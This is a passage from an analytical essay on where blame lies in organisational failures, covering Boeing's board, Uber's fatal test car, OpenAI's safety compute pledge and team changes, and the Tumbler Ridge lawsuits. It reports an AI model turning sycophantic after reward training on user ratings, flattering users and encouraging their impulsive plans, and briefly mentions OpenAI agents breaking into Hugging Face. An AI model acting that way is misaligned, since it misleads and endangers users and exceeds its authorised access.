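Neither an honest mistake nor ordinary carelessness breaches the duty. Delaware courts are reluctant to second-guess business decisions with hindsight. State law also allows a company's charter to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith, so shareholders usually have to prove one of those. The judge in *Caremark* added that a demanding test for liability helps companies recruit good directors. Under these rules, a board can be badly negligent without any director having to pay damages.

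Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, provided they were detailed enough. The shareholders said that before the crashes no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the board didn't discuss safety regularly and had no system for hearing employees' safety complaints. They said the directors treated the Lion Air crash mainly as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances. Zurn thought the crash was a red flag that the board had ignored. She inferred that the directors knew they were falling short, partly because the company had publicly claimed safety oversight that they hadn't carried out.

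The directors settled for $237.5 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in 2022. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to appoint an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

The case settled, so no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith. That matters less for moral blame, because negligence is enough. A director who sincerely assumed that the engineers and the FAA were taking care of safety might have a good defence under *Caremark*, but an aircraft manufacturer's board should have checked.

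### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to take over if the car made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and each time it discarded the data on her previous movements, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left.

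Even then it didn't brake. False alarms had been a problem, so Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any hard braking, while it checked the danger and gave the operator a chance to act. The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled that whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. Each choice had a sensible reason, but together they left Vasquez as the only protection against a sudden hazard. The car's warning reached her 0.2 seconds before the impact.

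Uber originally put two people in each car. In October 2017 it removed the second, who recorded data and helped watch the road. The remaining operator had to supervise a machine that usually worked, and people's attention tends to drift during such tasks. Managers could have checked for this on video from inside the cars, but rarely did.

The safety board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The board also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and too little protection against their inattention, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The state's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did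 also contributed.

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the prosecutor for Yavapai County, wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, though her letter didn't explain why. A grand jury in another county indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers said she had been checking work messages and only listening to a television programme. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Endangerment is a lesser offence, but in Arizona it requires recklessness, so she admitted a higher grade of fault than the original charge required.

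### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the system and, presumably, of the company that built it.

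This describes the legal outcome in Tempe quite well, since Vasquez has a conviction and Uber doesn't. But the idea applies only to blame that a person doesn't deserve, so the outcome alone doesn't prove that it applies here. Vasquez had some control, and she was at fault for not watching the road and braking. It seems unfair, though, that the law held only her responsible. Uber made her attention its last safeguard, removed the colleague who might have kept her alert and rarely checked on her, so it should have expected that safeguard to fail.

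Forkner's case is less clear, because he wasn't operating a machine and the jury acquitted him. But his job too put him in direct contact with people outside the company, and he left written evidence that made him easy to charge.

### Where observers put the blame

Experiments suggest that other people, like prosecutors, tend to focus on the nearest human. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary accidents in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only the human or only the machine had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, but when both had, as in Tempe, they blamed the machine less. The effect isn't universal. A later experiment found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

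Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign blame that they would like to place on an AI system but can't. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four stories about accidental harm. In one story, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Then they learned that an AI can't be legally at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

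About 36% of the jurors had blamed the AI in at least one story, which produced 97 verdicts to compare. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user rather than the company. One juror had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the company's fell to 30%.

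The 73% figure assumes that the company should inherit all of the AI's blame, as an employer answers for an employee. If the AI's share should instead be spread in proportion to the blame that everyone already had, only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%) gave the victim or user too much blame. Nguyen and colleagues report both figures and don't fully commit to either assumption. Choosing between them requires an argument about what companies owe, which a survey of jurors can't provide. In two of the stories, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so giving it the AI's blame might not have been fair.

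Jurors can also treat companies more harshly than people. In *Responses to Corporate versus Individual Wrongdoing* (1989), Valerie Hans and David Ermann had students read about workers who became ill after clearing land that contained toxic waste. Some read that a Mr Jones had hired the workers, and others that the Jones Corporation had. The facts were otherwise the same, but the students judged the corporation more reckless and more liable. In six experiments reported in *Organizations Appear More Unethical than Individuals* (2019), Arthur Jago and Jeffrey Pfeffer found that people rated the same misconduct as worse when an organisation committed it, partly because they assumed that it did more harm.

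Some of this may be prejudice, but some of it may be correct. A corporation can usually afford a soil test and employ someone who knows it needs one, so it may be more at fault than Mr Jones for not doing one. The experiments compared a company with a separate individual, not with its own staff, so they don't show how to divide blame between Boeing and Forkner. The mock-juror study didn't separate the company from its managers or board.

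Even a result that matched these cases exactly would show only whom people blame. Those they blame less may be just as much at fault, like Feinberg's drunk drivers who got home safely.

### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* Boeing's managers directed staff not to create differences from the older 737 that might require more training. Nothing in the public record shows an instruction to hide one. Uber's rules forbade operators to use their phones while driving, but it also decided to delay the braking and remove the second operator.
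2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* Boeing's served cheap training. Forkner even pressed Lion Air to drop a request for simulator training, before its aircraft crashed. Kroll and colleagues say that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around MCAS. Uber's practice served testing with fewer staff and fewer false alarms, and it tolerated inattentive operators because hardly anyone checked on them.
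3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* Senior engineers at Boeing knew that MCAS had changed. Whether executives knew that the training group hadn't heard is unclear, and no trial examined it. At Uber, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, according to a report in The Information in December 2018. He warned that the cars were having too many accidents and recommended putting two people in each again. Anyone who read that and let the testing continue unchanged had at least been told of the risk.
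4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* Boeing's directors apparently knew little about safety, because they had no regular way of hearing about it. After the Lion Air crash they should have asked what MCAS could do and who had told the pilots. There is little public evidence about Uber's directors. They should have asked who was responsible for safety in the self-driving division, since it had no safety manager.
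5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* Boeing's executives and board could have urged airlines to ground the aircraft after the first crash, and the FAA could have ordered it. The FAA did so three days after the second. Vasquez could have stopped one car. Uber's managers could have stopped all of them, or put the second operator back.

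## OpenAI's promises to its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

The ferry, shuttle, aircraft and test-car failures came to light because people died and investigators then collected the documents. Nobody died when OpenAI reportedly failed to give its safety researchers the computing power it had promised. Outsiders know about it from the company's own posts, anonymous staff and a lawsuit about something else. But OpenAI had published the promise, so anyone can compare it with what the company then did.

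### The computing pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), written by Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and teams inside a developer compete for it.

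The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, which would become a smaller part of the total as the company acquired more chips. It was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, not for the team alone. The announcement said that "many teams" would contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count. It set no schedule or method of measurement, and it named nobody responsible for providing the computing power.

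Less than a year later, about six people familiar with the team said that it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that the team's capacity came from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but senior staff routinely refused this team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1–2%.

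One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team should have had a little over 4% by the time OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, so the New Yorker's figure of 1–2% would be well short, if it used the same base. If most of the compute was to come in the fourth year, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise, because the four years don't end until July 2027. But a team with four years to solve a problem can't do much with compute that arrives in the last one, and OpenAI dissolved this team before the first year was over.

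A better defence would be that other teams used some of the promised compute on the same problem. Kahn's sources described only what Superalignment received, so their account doesn't rule this out.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week Sutskever left. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and, more broadly, that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking OpenAI's employees to change its culture (Goldman, 2024). OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

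Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted to emphasise testing models under development much more than theoretical approaches to future ones. That could be a good reason to move resources, since researchers can run experiments on a system that exists. But it doesn't explain why executives had refused the team's requests in earlier months, and the passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

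Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign an agreement that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that OpenAI had never used it. The agreement was meant to keep former staff quiet, and it could do so whether or not Altman had read it. If he didn't know about the provision, the company had an aim that its chief executive didn't share, though he might still be at fault for not knowing what his company made people sign.

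### Three explanations for the missing compute

If Kahn's sources are right and no other team made up the difference, OpenAI may never have meant to keep the pledge. It may also have meant to keep it but later put other demands first, or had no one with the authority to enforce it. The public would see the same thing in each case.

OpenAI had a motive to make the promise insincerely, because the announcement was also a recruitment notice and a large supply of chips attracts researchers. But Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement, and they probably wouldn't have promised chips that they didn't expect to receive. If anyone was insincere, it was more likely the executives who controlled the chips and let the announcement go out. They would then have deceived their own colleagues as well as the public, and the fault would lie mainly in managers' intent.

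It is more plausible that other demands outweighed the pledge. Five of the sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then lost the fight over his return. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work. He had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments about its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which counts against this explanation. A company may reasonably change its plans when circumstances change, but it should say so, especially to people who took jobs because of the original plan.

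OpenAI may also never have told the people who drew up its budget to honour the pledge. Each quarter they would have compared Superalignment's request with everyone else's and given the team what seemed reasonable. This explanation fits Kahn's account best, since the team had to use the ordinary budget, nobody had defined the 20%, and the team's share depended heavily on one man's influence. Nobody need have lied in that case, but the company and whoever approved the announcement would have been negligent to publish a promise of this size without giving anyone the job of keeping it. The executives who turned down the extra requests would have a weaker excuse, because they presumably knew about the promise.

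The first quarterly compute budget after the announcement, together with the instructions to the people who prepared it, is the evidence most likely to settle the matter. If the company reserved a large share for alignment in that budget and cut it in later ones, the promise was probably sincere and other demands outweighed it. The minutes of the later meetings should give the reasons. If the company reserved nothing special and gave the people preparing the budget no instructions about the pledge, it had given nobody the authority to enforce it. To show insincerity, an investigator would need evidence from 5 July or earlier, such as a message in which an executive approved the announcement while planning not to supply the chips. A similar message from October might only show that the executive had changed their mind.

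### Whether the board could have enforced the pledge

The non-profit board that then controlled OpenAI was the obvious body to hold executives to the promise, because it could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days.

Several people involved testified under oath in 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said the dismissal had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to board oversight, as Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026). Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that Altman hadn't told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to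 *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had collected evidence for about a year. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

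The allegation closest to safety practice concerned the GPT-4 Turbo model. McCauley said Altman had wrongly claimed to have legal advice that the model didn't need a review by an internal safety board before its launch in India. Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert witness on non-profit organisations, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and misled others about whether it needed one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His opinion depended on that assumption and wasn't evidence for it.

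Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims were about OpenAI's mission, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman was candid with his directors.

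The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, said that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also said that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct didn't make that necessary. According to Tech Brew, the review produced no written report, so outsiders can't check its reasoning. The conclusion is compatible with Toner's testimony, which was mostly about trust. But a board also needs information it can trust to oversee safety.

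The directors had much less power in practice than on paper. Staff rebelled, and Sutskever signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he testified he did to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all left the board. A director who wanted to enforce the computing pledge would have learned from this that if the board dismissed the chief executive, the company might lose its staff and the directors might lose their seats. The board had milder options, such as asking each quarter how much compute the team had received, but these depended on executives giving accurate answers.

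### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

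Part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company thinks its changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

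OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally went well. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different groups of users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try out each new model by hand, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance.

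OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call". Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*.

The testers were experienced model designers who judged whether a model behaved as it should. They wanted the update to feel right, but the review doesn't say that they asked anyone to stop it. Whoever spoke for the product presumably wanted an update that users would like, and had figures showing that they did. The review names no product team or decision-maker, so this aim is inferred from the evidence that was given more weight. Nobody on either side seems to have wanted a model that encouraged people's worst impulses.

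OpenAI's aim is harder to work out. Its Model Spec, which sets out publicly how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false statements, and used them more to track progress than to stop releases. A model could therefore break the company's published standard and still pass. In practice, OpenAI aimed to release updates that users liked unless a test showed a danger of a kind it already measured. The launch rules are better evidence of this than the April decision, because they applied to other updates too. The testers had a similar difficulty to Thiokol's engineers, who couldn't put a number on their concern about the cold.

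OpenAI was probably negligent here, but not reckless, because those who approved the launch don't seem to have known what was wrong with the model. They did have a warning that something was wrong, and could have delayed the update for a few days to find out what. The company deserves credit for admitting the mistake. But its review uses "we" throughout, which assigns equal responsibility to whoever made the decision and the testers who doubted the update.

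OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. This is a better promise than the computing pledge because it changes a procedure, and an investigator could check it by finding a later update that users liked and testers didn't. But the review doesn't specify whose objection would be enough to stop a launch.

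### Reorganising the safety teams

Superalignment was the first of several safety teams that OpenAI dissolved or moved. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as a person, had left by August 2024. OpenAI later disbanded a team working on AGI readiness.

OpenAI formed the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month Superalignment ended. Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own management. When OpenAI made the committee independent that September, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Formally, this gave directors a power stronger than asking questions but short of dismissing the chief executive. It is unclear whether they would use it against Altman, since Tech Brew describes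 the board as filled with his allies.

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. The company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*).

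Chen's reason is a serious one, because safety staff who work with a model's developers can change its training, while those who see it only just before launch can do little except object. But a person who answers for both research and safety may find it harder to hold back the research. NASA's Marshall centre had a similar arrangement before the *Challenger* launch, whereas Boeing moved its engineers after its crashes so that they no longer reported to the business units. The reporting line alone doesn't show whether research or safety will take priority. A record of the launches that safety staff had delayed or changed would be much better evidence.

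In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered the story. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's outlet that the company had "not disbanded" the team, and that the leaders for the separate risks all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

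Much of this dispute is about words, since nobody contests how the work is divided among those leaders, as Constantin notes. Her stronger criticism is that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI could answer that Jain sees them together, but whether she does depends on what her staff tell her and how much time she has to compare their accounts.

These changes suggest that OpenAI prefers to spread safety work through its research organisation instead of keeping it in separate teams, but they don't show that the company wants less of it. Each reorganisation still makes earlier promises harder to enforce, because the people who were supposed to benefit are no longer together to press for them.

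### The five questions

1. *What did the adopted rules and decisions say?* The pledge promised a fifth of the compute then secured, while the quarterly budgets gave the team far less. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, while the launch rules allowed it through.
2. *What aim did the settled practice serve?* Leike thought that it served products. The launch rules support him to some extent, because good user ratings could outweigh testers' doubts. The compute budgets are weaker support, since nobody has said publicly which work got the chips instead.
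3. *What did senior managers know and decide?* McGrew and Murati knew about the refused requests, if Kahn's sources are right. Those sources don't say whether Altman took part. Someone approved the GPT-4o update knowing that testers had doubts, but the company hasn't said who.
4. *What did the board know, and what should it have asked?* Its former directors say that they weren't told about important launches. They should have asked which executive was responsible for delivering the compute, and how anyone would measure it. The present committee should ask to see testers' objections before a launch, including those that nobody can yet put into figures.
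5. *Who had the authority to stop the activity and did not use it?* The executives who allocated compute could have approved the requests, and Altman could presumably have ordered them to. Whoever approved the GPT-4o update could have waited. Leike could only ask for chips and, when that failed, resign.

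## The Tumbler Ridge account: a disputed decision not to call the police

Some of OpenAI's safety staff investigate users instead of testing models. In June 2025 the company reviewed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been writing about gun violence. It closed the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, shot dead five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

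OpenAI and the people suing it agree on that much, but they dispute who decided not to call the police, whether that decision overruled OpenAI's own investigators, and why it was made. No court had ruled on these questions by early December 2026, so the lawsuits' claims about them are still allegations.

### What OpenAI says happened

An automated system flagged the account, and staff then looked at it. Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it considered telling the police but didn't. OpenAI says its rule is to notify police when conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that Van Rootselaar's messages didn't meet that threshold. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it learned about only after the shooting.

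In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). He went beyond condolences and apologised for a specific omission. But people can regret a decision that was reasonable when they made it, so the apology doesn't settle whether anyone was at fault in June 2025.

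### What the lawsuits allege

The allegations have become more specific. In March the family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom Van Rootselaar shot three times, sued OpenAI in British Columbia. Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports their claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police, but the company's leaders turned them down. Seven suits filed in California in April make a similar allegation about a safety team. They also claim that GPT-4o was a defective product, designed to go along with users' violent thoughts.

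Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, and these say who was responsible. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. The global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, allegedly overruled it. One complaint says "on information and belief" that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or somebody under him made the decision, and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for things their clients believe but can't yet vouch for themselves. The claim about Lehane and Altman is therefore among the least certain in the complaints, although it would matter a great deal to who deserves the blame. (The suits name Altman as a defendant, but not Lehane.)

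Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no role. In the statement that Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended calling the police, who made the decision, or whether Altman approved it.

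The number of people who wanted to call the police is unclear too. By November the plaintiffs were referring to two employees who had reviewed the account and recommended calling the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Two and twelve could both be right, if two people did the review and others joined the discussion. Still, a manager who disagreed with two reviewers is easier to excuse than one who disagreed with twelve people.

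### What the courts have decided

In November OpenAI and Altman asked a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 suits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, since they are not licensed psychotherapists, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. They also said that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. These figures include messages sent after June, which makes them less useful for judging the decision made that month.

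If Corley accepts the argument about duty, the cases could end without anyone establishing who made the decision. That would settle OpenAI's legal liability in those suits, but not who is morally to blame.

In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Corley refused to keep most of the conversations secret and ordered unredacted versions of the complaints by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Outsiders will be able to compare what Van Rootselaar wrote with OpenAI's threshold, but will learn less about the company's reasons. On 17 December Corley was due to hear OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia. The province, which is also suing, objects that the most important evidence, including the company's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting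 Suit Must Stay In US*).

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has separately ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, after the company didn't provide information about its policies and practices. The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) that OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The company may have good legal grounds, but Bovens defines accountability as requiring an actor to answer a forum's questions, and Altman didn't do that by apologising.

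### The case for a high threshold

Very few people who write to a chatbot about violence go on to commit it, so even an accurate review can lead a company to send the police mostly false reports. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million users write about violence in a month and ten of them will attack somebody. If reviewers catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the others, the company would send the police nine real cases and about a thousand false ones, so less than 1% of its reports would be right.

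A false report could send armed police to somebody who was writing a crime novel, or who had described violent thoughts because they frightened him. If users expect this, some troubled people will stop talking to the chatbot, including those it might have persuaded to get help. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that overly strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them, and that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear. Other users are suing OpenAI, complaining that "strangers" review millions of private chats (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

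These are good reasons not to report every flagged account, but weaker reasons for ignoring trained investigators who have read the conversations and think the police should know. By then the company has already intruded on the user's privacy, though passing the messages to the police intrudes further, and the investigators have presumably ruled out most of the users who were writing fiction. How much weight their recommendation deserved depends on how often they made one. A team that asks to call the police twice a year is probably worth listening to, whereas daily requests would usually be wrong.

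Besides calling the police or just closing the account, OpenAI could have asked an outside expert for a second opinion or watched for the user's return. Closing an account does little to protect other people if the user can open another one.

### How the blame depends on the facts

OpenAI says it applied its threshold correctly. This could be true even if the investigators found a credible threat, because the rule also requires the risk to be imminent, and the attack came eight months later. But somebody may plan a school shooting for months, and if the company waits until the attack is imminent, the police will have very little time to prevent it. On these facts, the people who applied the rule did what the company asked, so any fault lies with the policy and those who adopted it. They may have made a reasonable mistake, or none, if they consulted experts on violence and chose a strict rule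 to protect users' privacy, but they were negligent if they never asked how long attackers tend to plan.

The March claim that employees thought the risk *was* imminent is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's position. If they were right under the rule and a manager overruled them to protect the company's reputation, the manager would bear most of the blame. According to Claims Journal, the September suits say that the risk of deaths "never factored into the calculation", or that the company accepted that risk to protect its brand. The manager would be negligent in the first case and reckless in the second. If Altman did ratify the decision, his fault would depend on whether he saw the investigators' reasons or just a line saying that the case didn't qualify. Protecting the brand was also the company's own aim if global affairs staff routinely vetoed referrals for that reason, but probably not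 if one executive broke the rule once.

Another possibility is that nobody knew exactly what the rule meant. "Imminent" could mean today, this month, or as soon as the user gets a gun. The investigators and whoever overruled them could have read the same messages and honestly disagreed about whether the rule applied. In that case the organisation was at fault for relying on such a vague word in decisions about people's lives, and so were the managers who could have defined it and didn't. Kwon says that the teams under him define these standards, so he would be partly responsible for the vagueness.

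An investigator could test this explanation by giving the messages available in June to several people trained on the rule, without telling them what happened later. If they split evenly on whether to call the police, the rule was unclear. If nearly all would have called, the person who decided not to has much more to justify.

The most useful document would be the reply to the investigators' recommendation, if they made one. A reply that the risk wasn't imminent would support OpenAI's account, and one about newspaper headlines would support the plaintiffs'. The investigator would also need the rule as it stood in June 2025. OpenAI has since agreed to new policies for working with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, but changing a rule after a disaster doesn't prove that the old one was negligent.

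### What reporting lines can show

The argument about Lehane is partly about OpenAI's reporting lines. A company chooses who can overrule whom, and people tend to bring the concerns of their own job to a decision. If the head of public relations has the last word on calling the police, worries about publicity will probably decide the matter sometimes, whoever holds the post, as in Pettit's analogy of the boiling flask. Reporting lines are therefore evidence of what an organisation is set up to do, even if nobody who works there wants the resulting harm.

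Kwon's account isn't entirely reassuring on this point, because he is responsible for strategy, and the legal department, which also reports to him, presumably considers the risk of lawsuits as well as public safety. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. The conflict of interest is real, but almost every company has it, since every reporting line ends with a chief executive who has to think about money. It doesn't show that money or reputation decided this case.

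Charts are limited evidence in other ways too. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly, so the reporting lines may have changed between the decision in June 2025 and September 2026, when Kwon described who reports to him. Lehane's team could also have settled the matter with a telephone call even if the investigators had never worked for him, so Kwon's denial that Lehane was involved matters more than his denial about the reporting line. Conversely, an executive who can overrule investigators may never do so.

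A log of the investigators' past recommendations would be better evidence than the chart. It should show how often they wanted to call the police, who refused, and why. OpenAI does report some users. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* mentions that the company alerted the FBI to a man who had used ChatGPT to detail violent plans against his former partner. But one example can't show how it treated most recommendations.

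### Florida's lawsuit and criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is pursuing OpenAI over other harms, including a shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025 that killed two people. The accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice beforehand. Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of the company in April 2026 and filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman in June.

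The civil suit covers more than the shooting. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product and suppressed internal warnings, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* counts ten claims. Strict liability depends on whether the product was defective, and negligence on how much care OpenAI took, so neither requires proof of anyone's state of mind.

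Fraudulent misrepresentation is harder to prove, because someone must have made a false statement knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true. Florida would have to show that the people responsible for the public claims about ChatGPT had read the internal warnings or avoided reading them.

The state would also need evidence about Altman himself, since running a company doesn't normally make someone liable for everything it does. The most damaging evidence would be a message warning him of a particular danger, followed by a public statement from him denying it. Without something like that, the claims against the company would probably be stronger than those against him.

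OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, but a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to a September report, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026). Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts have no authority over him. On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, describes the request but mentions no decision on it.

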